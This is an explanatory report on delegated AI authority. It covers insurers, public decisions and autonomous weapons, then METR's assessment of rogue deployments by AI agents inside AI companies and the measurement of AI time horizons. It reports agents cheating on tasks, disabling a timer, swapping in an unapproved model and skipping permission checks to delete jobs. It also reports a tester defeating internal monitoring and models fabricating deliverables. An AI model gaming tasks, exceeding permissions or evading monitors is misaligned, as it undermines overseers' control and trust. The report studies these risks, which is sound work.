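Newer examples come from American health insurers, though most of these are private. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. A doctor formally made each decision, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report and said that the software sped up payment for routine procedures.

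Patients who appeal a denial often win. KFF, a health policy research group, found that private insurers in Medicare Advantage, part of the US public program for older people, denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won at least partly in 82% of those appeals. These figures include denials in which software played no part, and people are presumably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million or so denials. If only a quarter of those would have been overturned, about 700,000 wrong decisions were left standing.

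One way to reduce the danger is to let software approve requests but leave refusals to people. Canada's immigration department lets software approve the eligibility of some routine visitor-visa applicants, while officers handle the refusals. Medicare's WISeR trial, which began in six states in January 2026, lets companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments but requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse. This division is sensible because the person harmed by a wrong refusal often can't wait for an appeal. But Medicare pays the WISeR companies a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to refuse more, and the Cigna case shows that clinicians can sign refusals with little review.

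### Force

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It allows such weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from these reviews some defensive systems that people supervise, such as those that protect bases and ships from sudden missile attacks.

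The Patriot air defense system has long had an automatic mode in which it can fire unless its crew stops it, because an incoming missile can leave too little time for discussion. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the system had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned in training to trust the software.

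This happened partly because friendly flights far outnumbered real threats, so even an error rate that looks tiny in testing could be deadly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If each flight had passed one battery, and the system had mistaken only one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would still have targeted about two friendly aircraft.

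Other military AI leaves the decision to fire with people but changes how they make it. Maven, a Pentagon system, uses AI to pick out possible targets in satellite images and other data. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) found that an Army unit using Maven matched the work of one of the best targeting teams of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of 2,000. A much smaller staff producing as many targets has less time for each, though the change is simply more efficient if people still check every target carefully.

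Reports from Gaza suggest that this check can be weak. In 2024, +972 Magazine quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target, even though they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the people who approved strikes had about as little influence over them as Poland's clerks had over the scores.

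The Pentagon intends to use autonomous weapons much more widely. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It would advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). An internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants to launch the command by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress (Weeks 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). The command would give autonomous weapons a four-star commander and a claim on the budget, which would probably increase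 the number in use, but it wouldn't by itself change which decisions a weapon is allowed to make.

International rules are further off. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed to keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed this. The final agreement aims for new rules within two years but leaves open whether they will be binding, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots'* (The News International, 2026). If both timetables hold, the American command will have been operating for about a year before the rules exist. Even then, the rules may have the least effect in the countries where they would matter most, because those that most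 opposed binding rules are among the biggest arms producers.

### How the four areas compare

| Area | What a machine may decide alone | Main limit | Who can reverse it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money: purchases | What to buy and when, within the user's instructions | Spending caps, approved merchants, wallet balance | Merchant or card issuer; for cryptocurrency, only the recipient | No reliable total; Visa forecast millions of users by the end of 2026 |
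| Money: trading | Individual orders, in fractions of a second | Automatic limits at the broker | The exchange, if prices were far from normal | Around half of US share trading |
| Medicine | In Utah, acne treatments from a fixed list after the first 100 patients | Approved drugs, physician review | A clinician can change the treatment | Hundreds of patients |
| Public decisions | Formerly fraud findings in Michigan; now some approvals | Human sign-off on refusals in some programs | Officials and courts, usually on appeal | Over 40,000 fraud findings by computer alone in Michigan |
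| Force | When to fire, in some defensive systems | Where and when commanders switch the weapon on; official review | Nobody, after impact | Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003; no public count of autonomous attacks |

Weapons most clearly combine high stakes with actions that are hard to reverse. Trading comes next, because a faulty program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone reacts, though exchanges can halt trading and the losses are only financial. Public decisions can be appealed, but the people affected may not know this, and one software error can affect tens of thousands of them at once. Utah's pilot programs are the least worrying at their current size, and their risk will depend mainly on which drugs the state adds.

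In all four areas, people can still withdraw the authority they have given these systems, even when they can't reverse a decision already made. A crew can take Patriot out of automatic mode, although nothing can undo the deaths of the aircrews killed in 2003. Poland abolished its scoring system, and Utah's agreements expire after 12 months unless the state extends them.

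## What may AI agents do inside the companies that build them?

AI companies use their strongest models before anyone else can. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it. It also has an apparently stronger model, known only as "Model 2", that it doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff use such models to work on the code and computers that will produce the next ones, so sabotage inside an AI company could carry over into later models.

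Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) attributes a substantial fraction of the catastrophic risk from sabotage by its models to their use inside the company. Models are likely to get many of their most powerful tools there first, and it is where they can most easily reach large amounts of computing power.

Outsiders see little of what AI agents may do inside these companies. They can test a released model, but they need an invitation to test one that stays inside the company, or to test the company's access controls. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) had asked Anthropic which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach, and wrote again to complain that the company hadn't fully answered.

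### METR's assessment of four companies

The best outside evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence, wrote a private report for each company, and published its overall conclusions in May. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

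METR assessed whole companies rather than single models. That makes sense because how dangerous a model is depends partly on what it can access and who monitors it, and a test of the model alone can't measure either.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies. At Anthropic, Opus 4.6 worked on research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without a human operator. But none of the 16 employees Anthropic asked thought that better tooling could make it a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months.

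Reliance on agents has grown since then. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Kokotajlo (2026) goes further in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, saying that AIs write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Code is only part of the work. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. How much authority this represents depends on what counts as leading, but such a large rise within months is hard to explain by definitions alone.

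### Permissions and human review

An agent usually gets its permissions from the employee who starts it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a detailed account of METR's findings, describes agents that use an employee's normal tools, often without asking for approval before each action. An agent working for a research scientist may be able to do nearly everything the scientist can, including starting jobs on the company's cloud computers. But permissions that are reasonable for one scientist, who works at human speed and could lose their career, may be much too broad for a dozen agents running overnight.

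The most sensitive resources have extra protection. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people must approve access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. As of May, Google planned a similar rule, while 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) says that Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, had no permission to manage access controls, so it wasn't supposed to decide what it or other agents could access. But the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was worried about, and the company wrote that it "cannot rely solely on limited affordances" to rule any of them out.

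Human review was strictest for code. In February, Anthropic required manual review of all code before it entered the company's shared codebases. Claude also reviewed the code but couldn't block it. This rule guards against an agent slipping a flaw into important software, if reviewers read carefully. Chen and Stratton found that review had become the bottleneck at ordinary firms that adopted agents, and Anthropic's reviewers presumably face at least as much pressure.

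Code review also doesn't cover what agents do while they work, such as running experiments or deleting files. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts one example that Anthropic disclosed in August. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that could skip permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed the problem only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because its monitoring didn't cover these agents. New controls would very likely have stopped them from skipping the checks.

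### Could agents start a rogue deployment?

METR was mainly interested in rogue deployments, which go a step beyond that accident. It defines one as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The agents on Anthropic's cluster came close, since nobody was watching them, but they were working on a task an employee had assigned. METR considered whether agents in February and March had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

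The most likely motive was to finish an assigned task. Companies train agents to do this and often limit the computing power each task may use, so an agent might take more than its share. METR's evidence comes mostly from agents' behavior on difficult tasks, where cheating was routine. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Another agent, which was supposed to make a program run faster, disabled the timer instead.

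In the most relevant case, testers told Opus 4.6 to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. Opus wrote in its reasoning that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 but that the scoring covered only the result. It then found a free model online and used that instead.

These examples show that agents will break rules to complete a task, but not that they want power. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The 80% figure also comes from an unusually hard task, and companies report far less cheating in their own tests. But an agent can start a rogue deployment without wanting power. Taking over spare machines to pass a test, without anyone's knowledge or agreement, fits the definition.

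AI agents also had the opportunity to misbehave. Companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior, but their quality varied. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a malicious model and defeated its monitoring with modest effort. But he had the advantage of planning in private. If Anthropic had monitored his notes as it can monitor a model's written reasoning, it would have caught him almost immediately. METR found that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within days, or at most weeks, and could then undo most of the damage.

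Means was the weakest of the three. Agents could take about as much computing power as their user had access to, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from a user who wasn't looking closely. They could also finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. For instance, they tried to justify suspicious actions with incoherent explanations.

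In one direct test of this weakness, Rein wrote 32 strategies for undermining Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective and half not, and the best internal Anthropic models scored near chance at telling them apart. The test was small enough that it could easily miss modest ability. If each strategy counts as one question, guessing would usually produce between 11 and 21 correct answers, and a model that was right 60% of the time would average 19. But a rogue agent would have to think of a good strategy itself and then carry it out without a serious mistake, which is much harder than recognizing one.

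METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but that "they did not have the means to make them highly robust". METR was judging what agents could have done, not reporting that any had done it. 80,000 Hours leaves out "plausibly", which makes the finding sound firmer than it is. As an example of "small", the gap that Rein found at Anthropic would have let an agent run roughly one copy of a frontier model.

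### What "robust" means

A rogue deployment is robust if it can survive the company's efforts to find it and shut it down. According to METR, agents in early 2026 could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or make one that would withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Suppose an agent starts a second agent on an employee's cloud account. If the second agent keeps running only because the employee never checks the account, the deployment is barely robust. Now suppose somebody notices an unexplained charge and security staff start to investigate. To stay hidden, the agent needs the bills, access records and network traffic all to fit some innocent explanation. If the staff find it anyway, they can revoke its access and switch off machines, even if this interrupts other work. A highly robust deployment would keep running even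 after the staff had investigated and taken these steps.

This is close to what Stix and colleagues call persistence, and it is a better guide to the danger than the number of rogue agents. A company can recover from a hundred agents that it can switch off in an afternoon, but even a few that it can't get rid of would be a real, if limited, loss of control. The measure depends on the company as well as the model, since the same agent would last longer at a company that reacted slowly or refused to interrupt its research.

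METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments "to increase substantially in the coming months". That forecast is reasonable because agents' main limitations were poor strategy and poor stealth. Companies are trying hard to improve agents' strategy because customers want agents that can plan, and an agent that plans better will probably also hide better.

METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published one by early December, so the first can't yet be compared with a later one. METR's other work since the first assessment has been narrower. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, METR reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims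 Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

### How much the companies could influence the result

METR acknowledges that a company could silently withdraw from its assessment at any point before approving the release of its non-public information. Four companies stayed, but readers can't know whether another joined and left. The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

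METR also depends on good relations with the companies. It objected to redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

All this probably made the companies look somewhat better. It casts little doubt on the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, since no company had an obvious reason to want that published, though METR argues for regular outside assessments and so has some interest in finding risks worth assessing. The finding that agents couldn't make such deployments robust is more doubtful, because a serious weakness that a company failed to mention could change it.

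METR replies that it had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in any of its earlier work of this kind. The companies had no right to approve the final publication. METR had less of both when it later reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own document and describes itself as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The four-company assessment therefore deserves more weight than most outside reviews, though METR itself says that this pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

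### Anthropic's ratings of its own risk

Anthropic also rates the risk from its models' misaligned actions, meaning roughly harmful actions that go against what the company intended. Its rating rose over the year:

| 2026 report | Most capable models covered | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
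| August | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Anthropic doesn't attach probabilities to these labels, so they show the direction of change but not its size. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, which are far worse than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in California's law. It could therefore rate a risk "low" even if there were a substantial chance of an incident that California would call catastrophic.

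The February rating rested on two main arguments. The first was that Anthropic had found no sign that Opus 4.6 consistently pursued dangerous goals of its own. The second was that to cause a catastrophe, the model would have to complete a series of difficult steps without drawing attention, because even a handful of detected attempts could lead Anthropic to restrict or modify it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the rating in March but found parts of the reasoning weak. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do too much on its own was the survey of 16 employees, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR also suspected that models could tell that some of the tests were artificial, which would make good behavior in those tests less reassuring.

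METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. There is no such evidence for Model 2, because the public can't use it. Keeping a powerful model inside the company may prevent misuse by outsiders, but it also removes one way to find out whether the model is safe.

In April, Anthropic admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the development of Mythos Preview. It didn't consider the errors a significant safety risk for that model, but thought the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable ones. By August it had a more capable model, Model 2. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", which came after Mythos Preview.

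According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating in August mainly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". Thezvi is skeptical of those arguments, especially the claim that a model attempting something catastrophic would have to think about it so much that Anthropic would catch it at least once. Anthropic had, after all, failed to notice its own models breaking into real systems during tests until a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look.

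The objection is fair, but those break-ins happened in an outside company's test environment, which Anthropic watched less closely than it watches its own staff's agents. The deleted jobs are stronger evidence against Anthropic's argument because they involved internal agents with access to sensitive resources. If those agents had planned something worse, Anthropic would have had no record of it.

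Anthropic has since tightened its controls. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that conventional access controls and monitoring weren't designed for autonomous agents at the scale Anthropic now used them. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models, and it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. If these measures work, a rogue deployment at Anthropic would be harder to start and easier to find, which could partly offset the increase in robustness that METR expected from better models.

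## Can AI systems carry out long research projects on their own?

An agent would have to plan and carry out a long project to stay hidden from a company's security staff for weeks. It would need much the same ability to do AI research with little human help. Researchers usually measure this ability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

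Time horizons on tasks that a program can grade grew from about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. They appear to be far shorter on real research.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the measure. The tasks are mostly software jobs, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes the 228 tasks that METR used until recently and describes the procedure in detail.

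METR starts by timing software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations as the task's length. (If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

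Each model then attempts the same tasks several times without help, and the program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If *p* is the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person *t* hours, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length *t* at which *p* is one half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β).

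Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and β is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. The curve gives it an 88% chance of success on a one-hour task, 80% on a two-hour task and 23% on a task that takes a full working week. So its 80% horizon is only two hours.

A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can run unsupervised for ten hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software market, makes the same point. As in the comparison with Claude Code's 42-minute turns, the hours are a person's working time, not the model's. The model also gets clear instructions and a single goal, whereas an agent left alone in a company would probably face a series of tasks that depend on one another. If it had to complete five two-hour tasks in a row, with an 80% chance of success at each and no way to repair a failure, it would finish all five only about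 a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### How precise are the numbers?

The trend in horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and many of the longest had estimated rather than measured human completion times. METR's trend line left out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours.

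*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two engineers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which would hide some of the growth in horizons.

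The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. But they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### METR's November update and the trend

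METR published a new version of its measurements on November 20, 2026. The title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

Progress is still exponential on some kinds of work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Models did much worse at tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are relevant to research because researchers have to decide which experiments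 are worth running and whether an argument for a result holds up.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, and its later chart showed them doubling about every four. The difference becomes very large over several years, because horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) over *m* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. The table applies this formula to a 12-hour horizon and includes a slightly shorter doubling time of 3.6 months, at which horizons grow tenfold each year.

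| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | A 12-hour horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times | About 420 hours (two and a half months of full-time work) |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times | About 6,100 hours (three years) |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1,024 times | About 12,300 hours (six years) |

Shortening the doubling time by 10%, from 4 months to 3.6, doubles the projected time horizon after three years. An error in the starting point matters less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 2.3 times shorter than METR estimated, a trend with a four-month doubling time would reach any given length about five months later.

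The trend also might not continue. A program can grade METR's older tasks, and AI companies can train models directly on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. It warned that capabilities in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

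But people who expected a slowdown have also been wrong. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

### Are horizons shorter on real work?

The strongest challenge to these extrapolations comes from data from the AI companies themselves. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how well agents did the work of company staff. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

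Naam also cites an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare like with like, though they are still very large. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted by METR's trend or AI 2027, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress.

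This is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how reliably agents do everyday research work, but weaker evidence that the horizons are 33 times too long. The benchmark figure in the comparison comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into hours on METR's scale. METR didn't measure it directly. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and its agents may be better.

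Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam answers in an addendum. Impossible tasks make an 80% success rate much harder to reach. If no one can complete 15% of requests, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 25% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length.

Another of OpenAI's figures makes agents look much better. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If these agents are similar to the ones with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, their 50% horizon on real work is probably a couple of hours, or about ten times as long. In the illustration above, the 50% horizon was only five times the 80% one. So agents in real work seem to fail at a surprising number of short tasks but finish many long ones, and Naam's focus on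 the 80% horizon makes the shortfall look especially large.

This is partly because success depends on the kind of task as well as its length, so an average across different kinds can be a poor guide to performance on each. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

METR's horizons therefore show what a model can do once somebody has turned the work into a clear, self-contained problem with a checkable answer. The companies' internal data cover the requests researchers actually make, which may be vague or depend on things the agent hasn't been told. The internal data are more useful for predicting whether agents could take over a research department today.

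They are less useful for measuring growth, because researchers choose what to delegate. If people give a better model harder tasks of the same length, its success rate may hardly change. This seems to be happening to some extent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's agents as handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often.

### Can agents do whole jobs?

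Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own employees' work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. A model must find the relevant context, use tools and produce something that Epoch would accept from a person. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65% on average.

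In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the two models that top the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a leading benchmark score doesn't show that a model can do a real job.

A model earns points for the parts of a job it gets right, so October's score of 65% doesn't mean that a model could do 65% of the jobs. For example, a research plan can earn points for a good literature review even if its experiment is useless, which makes the whole plan useless. The test is small and reflects only Epoch's standards, though its staff are well placed to judge their own work.

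The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes its design. The index consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

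The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, while the runner-up, Opus 4.8, had reached 8.3%. Fable 5 still failed at most of the projects, but the best success rate had risen more than sixfold in about nine months.

Better models explain only part of that increase. For the July test, a second agent reviewed the first one's work as a demanding client might and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models. Testing agents this way is reasonable, since real users can also pay for more attempts, but it makes scores from different dates harder to compare.

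Projects that took people longer weren't consistently harder for the agents. An agent might finish a 30-hour data project but fail at a three-hour animation, so a client could learn very little from a horizon of "ten hours". 新智元 also reports that AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model. Agents that can't judge whether a job is finished will have trouble with long projects, because early mistakes they don't notice can ruin later work.

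### What about research projects that last weeks?

METR's tests of new Anthropic models focus on AI research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities with the tasks it had. But the model sometimes misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks".

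By September, METR's tests included Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 did very well on the training contest. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

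Epoch AI reached a similar view with a separate test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) summarizes the early evidence as "No".

AI agents can do substantial research alone when they can measure their own progress, as in a contest to make training faster. They can't yet reliably run a project of several weeks in which they must decide what to measure. The evidence for this is fairly strong because METR, Epoch and OpenAI's own staff all observed it in different kinds of work. It is much less certain how long this will remain true, given how quickly agents have improved on the Remote Labor Index.

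### How much do agents speed up research?

Agents that can't finish a project alone can still help people finish it sooner. Research speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI research. At a factor of two, a company would make a year's progress in six months.

This is hard to measure because researchers no longer want to work without AI. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025. METR began a new experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its data as unreliable. Many programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were presumably the most reluctant, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from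 $150 to $50 an hour, and it struggled to time people who ran several agents at once.

METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the first problem by giving everybody AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. (Fine-tuning gives an existing model some extra training.) People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

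That is a large improvement from one model to a later one, and random assignment makes it more credible than a survey result. But the pilot didn't measure the speed-up over working without AI, which would be higher if Opus 4.6 also helped. The participants worked on a single task whose result could be timed, which is the sort of task on which models do best. The pilot also counted only people's active time, so calendar time may have fallen by less if the agents kept running while their users did something else.

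Companies' own figures tend to measure activity rather than progress. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to its software as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it is based on the number of lines, not their quality. Surveys rely on workers' own estimates. In one by METR, 349 technical workers typically estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR saw reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

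OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), tracks how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. The heaviest users ran up computing bills of $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. This spending shows that OpenAI finds agents valuable, but it is a cost rather than a research result, and the company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures.

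The most important estimate comes from METR, which studied Anthropic in October with extensive access to internal information. METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, Newsroom America reports. Unlike the pilot's 1.8, this estimate covers a whole company's progress.

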